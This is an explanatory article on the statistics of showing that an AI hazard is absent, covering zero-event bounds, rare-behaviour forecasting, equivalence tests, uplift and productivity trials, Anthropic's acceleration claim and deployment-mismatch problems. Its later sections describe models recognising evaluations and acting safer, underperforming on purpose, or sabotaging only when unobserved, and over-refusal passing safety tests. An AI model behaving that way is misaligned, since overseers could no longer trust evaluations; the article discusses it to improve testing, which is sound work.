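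When a test compares rates of 1% and 0.5%, each clean trial multiplies the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower by about 0.995. A harmful output doubles the ratio, cancelling about 138 clean trials. If the model is very safe, the ratio falls steadily towards the lower limit, and the evaluator can stop there instead of completing a fixed number of trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

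No procedure can rule out a 1% rate at 95% confidence with fewer than 299 trials, because a model with that rate has more than a 5% chance of passing any shorter run cleanly. Sequential testing saves trials compared with larger tests that allow a few harms, but it can't lower this minimum. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited findings that a behaviour was absent had too little statistical power for the thresholds in the accompanying policy claims.

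A clean run is weaker evidence if the developer repeated the test until it got one. A model with a 1% harm rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials in a run. If the developer discards every failed run and tries again with fresh prompts, the chance of getting at least one clean run reaches about 50% after 14 tries. An outsider who hears only about the last run would think it had ruled out a 1% harm rate, which is the model's actual rate.

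Testing for several hazards also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. Suppose the developer tests ten hazards with 520 prompts each, and the true rate for every one is just above 0.57%. Each has nearly a 5% chance of a clean run, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look acceptable. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive for this setting, divides the permitted error by the number of hazards. This lowers the permitted error for each hazard from 5% to 0.5% and raises the bound from 520 clean trials to about 1%. Keeping the bound at 0.57% would take about 920 prompts per hazard.

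The other correction, due to Simes, ranks the results from strongest to weakest and relaxes the requirement as it moves down the list. Its basic form can show that at least one of the ten rates is below its limit, but not that all ten are. Stronger procedures built on the same idea can support claims about individual rates.

A developer that tests a model for ten hazards needs to correct for multiple testing if it will announce the absence of whichever hazards the tests didn't detect. It doesn't need the correction if it will release the model only when all ten tests are clean, because a model that exceeds the limit on even one hazard has at most a 5% chance of passing that hazard's test, and therefore of being released.

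Adding up separate bounds makes the opposite mistake. If ten independent runs are clean and each gives a 95% bound of 0.57%, the 95% bound on the sum of the ten rates is still only about 0.57%. If all ten rates were at their limits, for a total of 5.7%, the chance of ten clean runs would be about one in 10 trillion. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general point about medical risks that each use of the rule of three is pessimistic, and that the pessimism compounds when people combine the results.

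### Forecasting a harm that hasn't happened yet

At $1,000 per attempt, 3 million clean break-in attempts could cost $3 billion. Text prompts are cheaper to test, but a failure rate of one in a million may still be too high for a service that answers billions of requests. Several research groups have therefore tried to learn more from each trial than whether the behaviour occurred.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each request is to produce the harm. Because outputs are partly random, a request that gets a refusal today may have a one in 10,000 chance of getting dangerous instructions next time. The paper calls this chance the request's elicitation probability. It uses the highest probabilities measured to forecast the maximum in a much larger set of requests.

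The forecasting method assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability, the chance that the worst request produces the harm on a single try, shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose that chance is one in a million for the worst of 100 requests and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. The negative natural logarithms are about 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is two thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring the figure down to about 4.1. The developer would therefore forecast that the worst of 100,000 requests produces the harm about once in 60 tries, although trying each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have produced no harm.

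Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest scores and tested this method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, their estimate of the worst request's probability was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes and models they tried for this measure, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

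A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, since the true rate could be one in 100 when the forecast is one in 1,000. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole outputs and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

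The forecasts also rest on assumptions that a plain count doesn't need. The top ten scores must already show the shape of the extreme tail, but one strange request in a million might not fit the pattern. Real users must also send the same kinds of request as the testers. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption, and the researchers didn't study such attackers. They forecast across at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion would go far beyond what they checked.

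Work on the second assumption has begun. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study mathematically when tests on part of a family of tasks can support a claim about the whole family. They find that when tests span several environments, the number of samples needed depends on a measure of how much the environments differ.

### Making the rare output more common

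A tester can make the harm happen more often and then correct the estimate for that, instead of extrapolating. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by asking five small open models the same 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely output was taken for each question, 1.6% of the questions produced a harmful output. Over 10,000 samples per question, 74% produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

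Some of this rise may come from errors by the automated judge that scored the outputs. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless outputs to the same question about 63% of the time. But the comparison still shows why trying each prompt once is weak evidence of what happens when many people ask the same thing.

To avoid so many samples, Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model by pushing its internal activity in a harmful direction. They sample from this version and give each harmful output a weight:

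estimated harm rate = average of [harmful? × P(output from original) ÷ P(output from unsafe version)]

A clean run of plain trials would need almost 30,000 trials to rule out a harmful-output rate of one in 10,000. Importance sampling could estimate rates of around that size from 500 samples. It samples from an unsafe version of the model, then weights each harmful output to correct for how much more likely the unsafe version is to give it than the original. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful output, that output counts as one thousandth of a harm. Harmless outputs count as zero. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

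The method needs access to the probabilities that both versions assign to each output, which outside evaluators often lack. The unsafe version must also be able to produce every harmful output that the original can. If it almost never produces one kind of harmful output, 500 samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of the error. The method also estimates the harm rate for only one request at a time, and Angell's team found that harmless-looking rewordings could change that rate by several orders of magnitude.

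*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that uses only prompts and outputs and reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Suppose one prompt in ten gets an output of more than 1,000 words, one in ten of those prompts gets more than 5,000, and one in ten of those gets more than 20,000. The probability of an output of more than 20,000 words is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. At each step, RareTrap makes small changes to the prompts with the longest outputs and keeps the changed prompts whose outputs still pass the current threshold.

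RareTrap worked with as few as 200 evaluations, and the researchers ran it on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. But they tested it only on excessively long and repetitive outputs, where partial progress is easy to measure. That may not be possible for a break-in if every attempt looks like a complete failure until one succeeds. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

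*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates especially clearly the difference between showing that a harmful behaviour is present and showing that it is absent. They search for harmful outputs to one fixed prompt and calculate the exact probability of each by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the search finds two different harmful outputs with probabilities of one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, the model's harm rate for that prompt is at least 1.5 in 100,000. Provided that both outputs really are harmful, this lower bound is certain, however many others the search missed.

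A failed search gives no upper bound of that kind, because the harmful outputs may be among the vast number that nobody examined. Nazeri and colleagues therefore get their upper bound from the Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard method for a count of successes. The formula for a clean run is a special case of this method. The interval's guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence, so their upper bound on the harm rate is statistical, while their lower bound can be proven.

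### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers of safety-critical software met this problem decades earlier. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that software had met such a target. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no useful belief about it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then

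P(no failure for t more hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer would first have to watch a billion, which would take about 114,000 years on a single machine. By the same reasoning, 520 clean outputs would give even odds that the next 520 are clean, and about one chance in 1,900 that the next million are.

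An observer with strong prior grounds for confidence can reach a more favourable conclusion, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the conclusion then depends mostly on those grounds. Someone who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of a million clean hours, after testing it for only 1,000, essentially has to believe this before testing starts. Littlewood and Strigini note that methods without prior beliefs lead to the same conclusion.

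The conclusion someone draws from clean trials can depend heavily on their starting belief. Suppose two people both think there is a 50% chance that a model's harm rate is exactly zero. The first thinks that if the rate isn't zero, every value up to 100% is equally likely. After 520 clean trials, this person is 99.8% sure that the rate is zero. The second thinks that a nonzero rate is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from one in a million up to 100%, so a rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 is as likely as one between 10% and 100%. After the same trials, this person is about 66% sure. The first person is nearly certain mostly because they assumed that a harmful model would fail often.

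If a developer finds a harmful output after 400 clean ones and then retrains the model, the 400 clean outputs are evidence only about the old version. Littlewood and Strigini note that a software fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the fix is another long run without failures. In data they cite on large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer could therefore keep finding and removing faults for a long time without reaching these.

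A developer cannot easily avoid this arithmetic by adding safeguards either. Multiplying a model's failure rate by a filter's gives their combined failure rate only if the filter is no worse at catching harmful outputs on the requests where the model fails. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose 1% of requests are hard, and on these the model and the filter each fail 10% of the time, independently, while neither fails on the rest. Each then has an overall failure rate of one in 1,000, and multiplying those rates gives one in a million. But they fail together on one request in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

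Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available, and cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible. The doubt then shifts from the length of the tests to the equipment that runs them and the method that decides whether each result is correct.

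Nobody can read 3 million language model outputs by hand, so developers have to rely on an automated judge to find the harmful ones. If the judge catches only 80% of them, the developer has to divide the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs by 0.8, which raises it from 0.57% to 0.72%. If the judge always misses one kind of harmful output, the bound doesn't cover that kind at all. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe outputs would also raise about 300 false alarms in 3 million trials, and the run counts as clean only if people check all 300 and correctly dismiss every one.

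## When a comparison finds no difference

Many claims about hazards concern a difference between two groups, not how often one model does something. A developer may claim that a chatbot helps novices no more than a search engine would, that a new model is no worse than the old one, or that AI isn't greatly speeding up AI research. Studies of such claims often report "no significant difference", which is easy to mistake for "no difference".

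### What "not significant" leaves open

Suppose 50 untrained people try to take over a practice network with the model's help, and 50 others try with only the internet. Ten succeed with the model (20%) and six without it (12%). By convention, a difference is statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the model has no effect. This one doesn't meet that threshold, so the developer could truthfully report that the model gave no significant help. But the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about −7 to +23 percentage points, so the model might lower novices' success rate or nearly triple it.

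Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned against this misreading in a 1995 paper titled with the popular saying "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". The saying is false as a general rule about failed searches, but nearly right about a small study that reports only "not significant". *Statistical significance and its critics*, which cites their paper, explains that a test may have little chance of producing a significant result even if there is a meaningful effect.

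That chance is the study's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. To compare two harm rates, p₁ and p₂, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test, a developer needs about this many prompts for each model:

n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Kaur estimates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 if the test must also be able to detect a rise. Putting an upper bound of 1% on a single model's rate takes only 299 trials, provided the behaviour never appears. The comparison needs more because both rates are uncertain and they differ by only half a percentage point.

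A test with 520 prompts per model has only 22.6% power to detect that fall, and it would also miss most rises from 0.5% to 1%. A developer whose new model was twice as harmful as the old one would therefore probably find no significant increase.

Power plays the same role here as the detection rate does in a search for a hazard. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, a non-significant result has this likelihood ratio for an effect of the stated size:

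likelihood ratio = (1 − power) ÷ 0.95

The ratio is about 0.11 with 90% power but 0.81 with 22.6% power, which is very little evidence against the effect.

### Excluding a margin instead of excluding zero

An equivalence test can show that a difference is negligible. Before collecting data, researchers fix a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference, and they may claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions. If only an increase would be harmful, only the upper end of the interval has to be below the margin.

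An ordinary test of benefit assumes there is no effect unless the data exclude zero, whereas an equivalence test assumes the effect is at least as large as the margin unless the data exclude effects that large. A weak study therefore makes it harder to show that a hazard is negligible. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends equivalence tests and confidence intervals to biologists who want to show that there is no meaningful effect, because an ordinary p-value can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect.

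The two tests can give any combination of answers. In the table, the margin is an increase of 5 percentage points.

| Interval for the increase, in points | Does the model help at all? | Is the help below 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| +1 to +4 | Shown | Shown |
| +2 to +12 | Shown | Not shown |
| −3 to +3 | Not shown | Shown |
| −7 to +23 | Not shown | Not shown |

In the first row, the effect is statistically significant but negligibly small by the chosen standard. The practice-network study is in the last row, so neither a seller advertising that the model helps nor a developer denying that it does could rely on the result.

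Researchers have to set the margin before they see the interval, because afterwards they could pick a margin just outside it. A narrow margin requires a large study. If two models both have a harm rate of 1%, a developer needs to test each on about 4,900 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that the new model's rate is less than half a percentage point higher.

Some null results provide strong evidence that an effect is absent. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examined 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On average they strongly supported the absence of an effect, but the strength of that support varied widely and was generally greater in larger samples. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* points out that researchers who treat every null result as uninformative may waste time and money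 looking for an effect that doesn't exist.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial of whether language models help novices with hazardous laboratory skills found no significant difference in its main outcome. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. Participants received safety training but no protocols or technical instruction.

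The main outcome was success at three tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The observed difference was −1.4 percentage points.

With so few successes, a suitable interval is Newcombe's, which combines a separate 95% interval for each group. The rate with models could plausibly be as high as 12.6%, which is 7.4 points above the observed rate. The rate without them could be as low as 2.8%, or 3.7 points below the observed rate (the gaps come from unrounded figures). The upper limit for the difference is then

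−1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) = +6.9 points

The same method gives a lower limit of −9.9 points. Hong and colleagues also give a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the two rates. Together, the intervals show which benefits the trial rules out.

| Possible effect of the models on completion | Excluded at 95% confidence? |
|---|---|
| Increase of 21.6 points, which the researchers planned for | Yes |
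| Increase of 15 points, which experts and forecasters predicted | Yes |
| Increase of 10 points | Yes |
| Increase of 5 points | No |
| Three times the rate | Yes |
| Twice the rate | No |

The trial is therefore good evidence against the large benefit many people expected, but it doesn't show that the benefit was negligible. It doesn't rule out an increase of 5 percentage points, which would mean 50 more completions if 1,000 similar novices attempted the same tasks. A one-sided 95% bound, the kind that a clean run gives, is about 5.4 points, which is slightly lower than the two-sided limit but still doesn't exclude 5.

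Hong's team designed the trial to detect a benefit and didn't set a margin for showing there was none, so the table is an after-the-fact interpretation of the results. A trial would need roughly 420 people per group to have a 90% chance of showing that the increase is below 5 percentage points, assuming the true completion rate is 6.6% in both groups.

The trial had less power than planned because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers chose a sample size to give 90% power, assuming completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the 6.6% rate they saw without models, they estimate the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion, which would raise the rate to about 12.3%. On its own, a non-significant result is therefore about 0.67 times as likely if models double the odds as if they have no effect (a likelihood ratio of 0.67).

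Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with models were ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in the study and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models modestly lowering the success rate or more than doubling it.

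These results are for mid-2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the study. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. A developer also couldn't use the trial to show that a late-2026 model gives novices little help.

### Reading a trial of usefulness the other way

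A firm deciding whether to buy an AI tool has less reason to worry about a null result. The seller claims a benefit, and if the trial doesn't show one, the firm can decline to buy. METR's trial of AI coding tools even found that they slowed down the developers who took part.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 programmers do 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

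This result contradicts the claim that those tools sped up those programmers, but, as Becker and colleagues say, it doesn't show that AI tools are useless elsewhere. METR had also recently found that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours, and it was concerned that readers would overgeneralise from the slowdown (METR, 2025).

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. For ten of the original programmers, it estimated that AI cut task time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so a seller couldn't use either estimate to show a benefit.

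These estimates shouldn't reassure someone worried that AI is speeding up dangerous research either. At face value, both intervals exclude a twofold speed-up, since even a 38% cut in time means working only about 1.6 times as fast. But METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI tended to be missing from the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit.

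Missing those tasks pulls the estimate towards zero, which makes a benefit harder to find. If the trial had found a benefit anyway, the seller could argue that the real one was probably larger. But for a claim that AI has little effect, the same bias creates false reassurance.

Dropouts can also hide a difference. In the biology trial, the main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or attended too few sessions as failures, whichever group they were in. This is a standard precaution in a test of benefit. Among the 128 who attended regularly, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. That comparison may be biased, since people choose whether to keep attending. Still, a developer claiming that models give little help would have to address both analyses.

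### Anthropic's twofold margin

In September 2026, Anthropic made an absence claim with an explicit margin. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company's own measurements showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in how fast it develops its models. The margin is a doubling of speed, and the claim covers only acceleration that AI causes and that lasts.

The wording reports a failure to find a twofold acceleration, which is weaker than a finding that acceleration is below twofold, because a poor measure could miss a doubling. In its July documentation for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had said outright that the model did not cross its threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration. To exclude a doubling, Anthropic needs an upper limit below 2. According to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September document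 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which is a lower limit.

Anthropic took these measurements itself and added that external testing had produced consistent findings, but METR's part of that testing could not be conclusive. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, used five tasks, and said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

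A great deal can happen below a twofold margin. At 1.9 times its old pace, a company makes nearly two years' progress in one. Individual researchers can also speed up by much more than the company as a whole, because research depends on computing power as well as people. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model turns this into an output √8, or about 2.83, times as high. Kwa then applies a formula that Ryan Greenblatt suggested, which combines researchers' output with computing power. If computing power is held constant, the formula reduces to

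research speed-up = (increase in researcher output)^0.55

An increase of 2.83 times gives a research speed-up of only 1.77. On this model, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before the company reached its threshold. Kwa acknowledges that 2.83 may be too high, because AI may write longer or less useful code, and prefers an estimate of about 2.5, which would give a speed-up of about 1.66.

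Six weeks after Anthropic's September statement, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation with access to Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on an index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The whole interval is above 1, which shows that progress had accelerated, but it includes 2, so a doubling can't be ruled out.

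Not all of that acceleration counts towards the threshold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of it, a figure METR considers very uncertain. If 80% of the increase over the old pace came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. The upper end of METR's interval gives 2.4 times. The best guess is therefore below Anthropic's margin, but the evidence doesn't rule out a value above it.

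This doesn't prove Anthropic was wrong in September, because METR's data ran to late October and included unreleased models. But METR had also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed its threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

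Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and the programmers who felt faster while working more slowly are a good reason for caution. The benchmark index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may also exaggerate real progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't do much to narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes.

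## Whether the tests resemble real use

If 520 test requests produce no harmful outputs, that puts the rate of harmful outputs below 0.57%, but only for requests drawn from the same mix. After release, users decide what to send. If they send more of the kinds of request that are likely to produce harmful outputs than the testers did, the real rate can be far above 0.57%, even if the test was large enough and the testers counted the harmful outputs correctly.

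### When a rare kind of request becomes common

Suppose a model never gives harmful hacking help in reply to a short question, but gives it half the time when the request comes at the end of a long programming session. Requests of the second kind make up one in 1,000 of the developer's test requests, but one in five of the requests about hacking after release.

| | Short questions | Long sessions | Overall rate of harmful outputs |
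|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs per request | 0% | 50% | |
| Share of the test requests | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Share of requests after release | 80% | 20% | 10% |

The model produces no harmful output on the 520 test requests about 77% of the time. The developer would then report an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful outputs, which is correct for the test mix. Among real users, the rate is more than 17 times that bound. Adding requests in the same proportions wouldn't help much. With 6,000 requests, the test would probably reveal a harmful output, but the estimated rate would still be 200 times too low. If somebody thought to test the ends of long sessions, five requests there would reveal the problem 97% of the time.

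In principle, the gap can be as wide as possible. Kaur points out that all of a model's harmful outputs could come from a kind of request that almost never occurs in the test and makes up nearly all of real use. A clean run therefore sets no limit on the rate after release without some assumption that connects the two. One such assumption is that no kind of request is more than k times as common in use as in the test, which gives

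rate in use ≤ k × rate in the test

If k is 10, a bound of 0.57% for the test becomes 5.7% for real use. In the example k is 200, so the bound becomes 114%, which rules out nothing. k is infinite for any kind of request that the testers left out.

Kaur also compared two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The first method compared the words in the prompts, and the second used a small language model to compare their meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second. Their similarity to the real queries was 0.057 and 0.055, less than a third as high. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them wouldn't show that either represents real use.

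These numbers show that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary traffic, which is expected because most people aren't asking for anything harmful. Cooking questions would also resemble each other more than they resemble general traffic. The comparison provides little evidence about whether the benchmarks resemble requests from real attackers, which matter most for a claim about catastrophic misuse. Kaur acknowledges that a benchmark could differ from ordinary use and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intended. Checking this would take a large collection of real attack attempts, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur would rather see researchers build one than enlarge the existing benchmarks.

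An unrepresentative test can still establish a presence claim. If a model gives working attack instructions in reply to a bizarre prompt, that shows it can produce them, even if no user would send that prompt. Likewise, a correct ledger made from unusually tidy invoices shows that the bookkeeping model can handle tidy invoices. The mix of inputs matters for estimating how often the model will do the same thing in use. In a post about its audits of model behaviour, Anthropic says that how far a troubling transcript should change anyone's view of the risk after release depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise after release, and on whether the model would act the same way outside the audit.

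A firm buying the bookkeeping model can largely avoid the problem by testing it on last year's invoices, which probably resemble next year's. A developer trying to rule out misuse has no comparable record, because the people who will attempt attacks with the model haven't used it yet.

### Long conversations and refusal rates

Most safety benchmarks send one prompt and score one reply, but people have long conversations with chatbots. In guidance published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic recommended testing whole conversations and warned that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Finding no failures in 520 first replies therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in fifth replies.

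The measured rate of harm also depends on whether the test counts replies or conversations. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 20 replies has about an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. Business Standard reports that Anthropic fails the model if any reply in a simulated conversation is inappropriate. A second AI model plays the user and reacts to the tested model's replies, so the conversation can develop differently each time. Some harm is visible only across a whole conversation, because each question may look innocent even when the questions together show that the user wants to exploit somebody.

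Simulated users can be unrealistic. In its criteria for good evaluations, Anthropic asks evaluators to state how a simulated user may differ from a real one and to check the simulation against real use where they can. It also asks them to test the product that the claim is about. A test of the bare model through an API, for example, is poor evidence about a consumer chatbot.

The November guidance also warns against relying on refusal rates. A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would pass any test that counts a refusal as a clean trial, including the one with 520 requests. Its developer could then cite that result as evidence that the hazardous behaviour is absent. Anthropic also counts it as a failure when a model declines to engage with a user in a suicidal crisis who asks for help. The guidance therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful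 requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

Anthropic's last concern is whether anyone else could get the same result. According to Ryan, its guidance says that developers should document how they configured a test, because scores can change with details such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answer options are arranged. They should also report statistical uncertainty and check AI graders against human experts, since an AI grader may pass a reply that contains a warning even if harmful instructions follow. If a test's format affects the rate of harm, the highest rate is the safer one to use when claiming that a hazardous behaviour is absent. A seller who only has to show that a model can answer the questions may use any format in which it does so.

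### When the model recognises the test

Even when a test closely copies real requests, a model may recognise that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two ways a model could exploit it. The model could underperform on tests of ability, or it could appear safer and more cooperative than it is in real use.

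A model's ability to recognise a test is a bigger problem when testers are measuring propensity than when they are measuring ability. In a test of hacking ability, testers tell the model to break into a system, so a model that recognises the test can still show its skill, and if it holds back, fine-tuning may bring the skill out. A propensity test measures what the model does when nobody pushes it, and being watched could change that behaviour. Testers can't train the good behaviour away, because they would then be creating the tendency they were trying to measure.

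Suppose a model would sabotage 10% of its tasks in real use but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, it sabotages one test task in 1,000 on average and has about a 59% chance of completing 520 test tasks without sabotaging any. If it recognised only 5%, it would almost certainly sabotage at least one of the 520. Running more tests makes sabotage more likely to show up only if the model fails to recognise some of them.

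Recognising a test can also make a bad result misleading, because a model might misbehave after working out that the situation is artificial and nobody can get hurt. That misbehaviour would be weaker evidence of what the model does in real use.

According to Kumari's summary of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's models recognised in some scenarios that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks they may do this more consistently than researchers believe, and says that its methods for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect. It accepts that behavioural tests could therefore be weaker evidence about alignment.

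A model may notice that it is being evaluated without writing this down. For the main cases in its post about audits, Anthropic chose transcripts in which the model never mentioned being evaluated, but it calls this precaution far from sufficient.

Evaluators have responded by making tests more realistic. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, and the UK's AISI describes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* a test environment it built to imitate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Anthropic also wants evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) presents its alignment tests alongside an argument from prior expectations, based on experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. Monitoring after release is another source of such evidence, but Kumari reports that Anthropic has doubts about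 that too. Its models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers think, which would make it less certain that they can't exploit gaps in the monitoring.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried to remove both differences, in the requests and in the model's awareness of being tested, by testing new models on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the method in five steps.

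1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
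5. If the company releases the model, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

For instance, if the new model deceives the user about its tools in 30 of 300,000 replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. The last step is unusual in safety testing because it shows afterwards how wrong the test was.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden sexual content to lying about tools, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. The team changed the forecasting method after GPT-5.4 was already in use, so these weren't strictly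 pre-release forecasts. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

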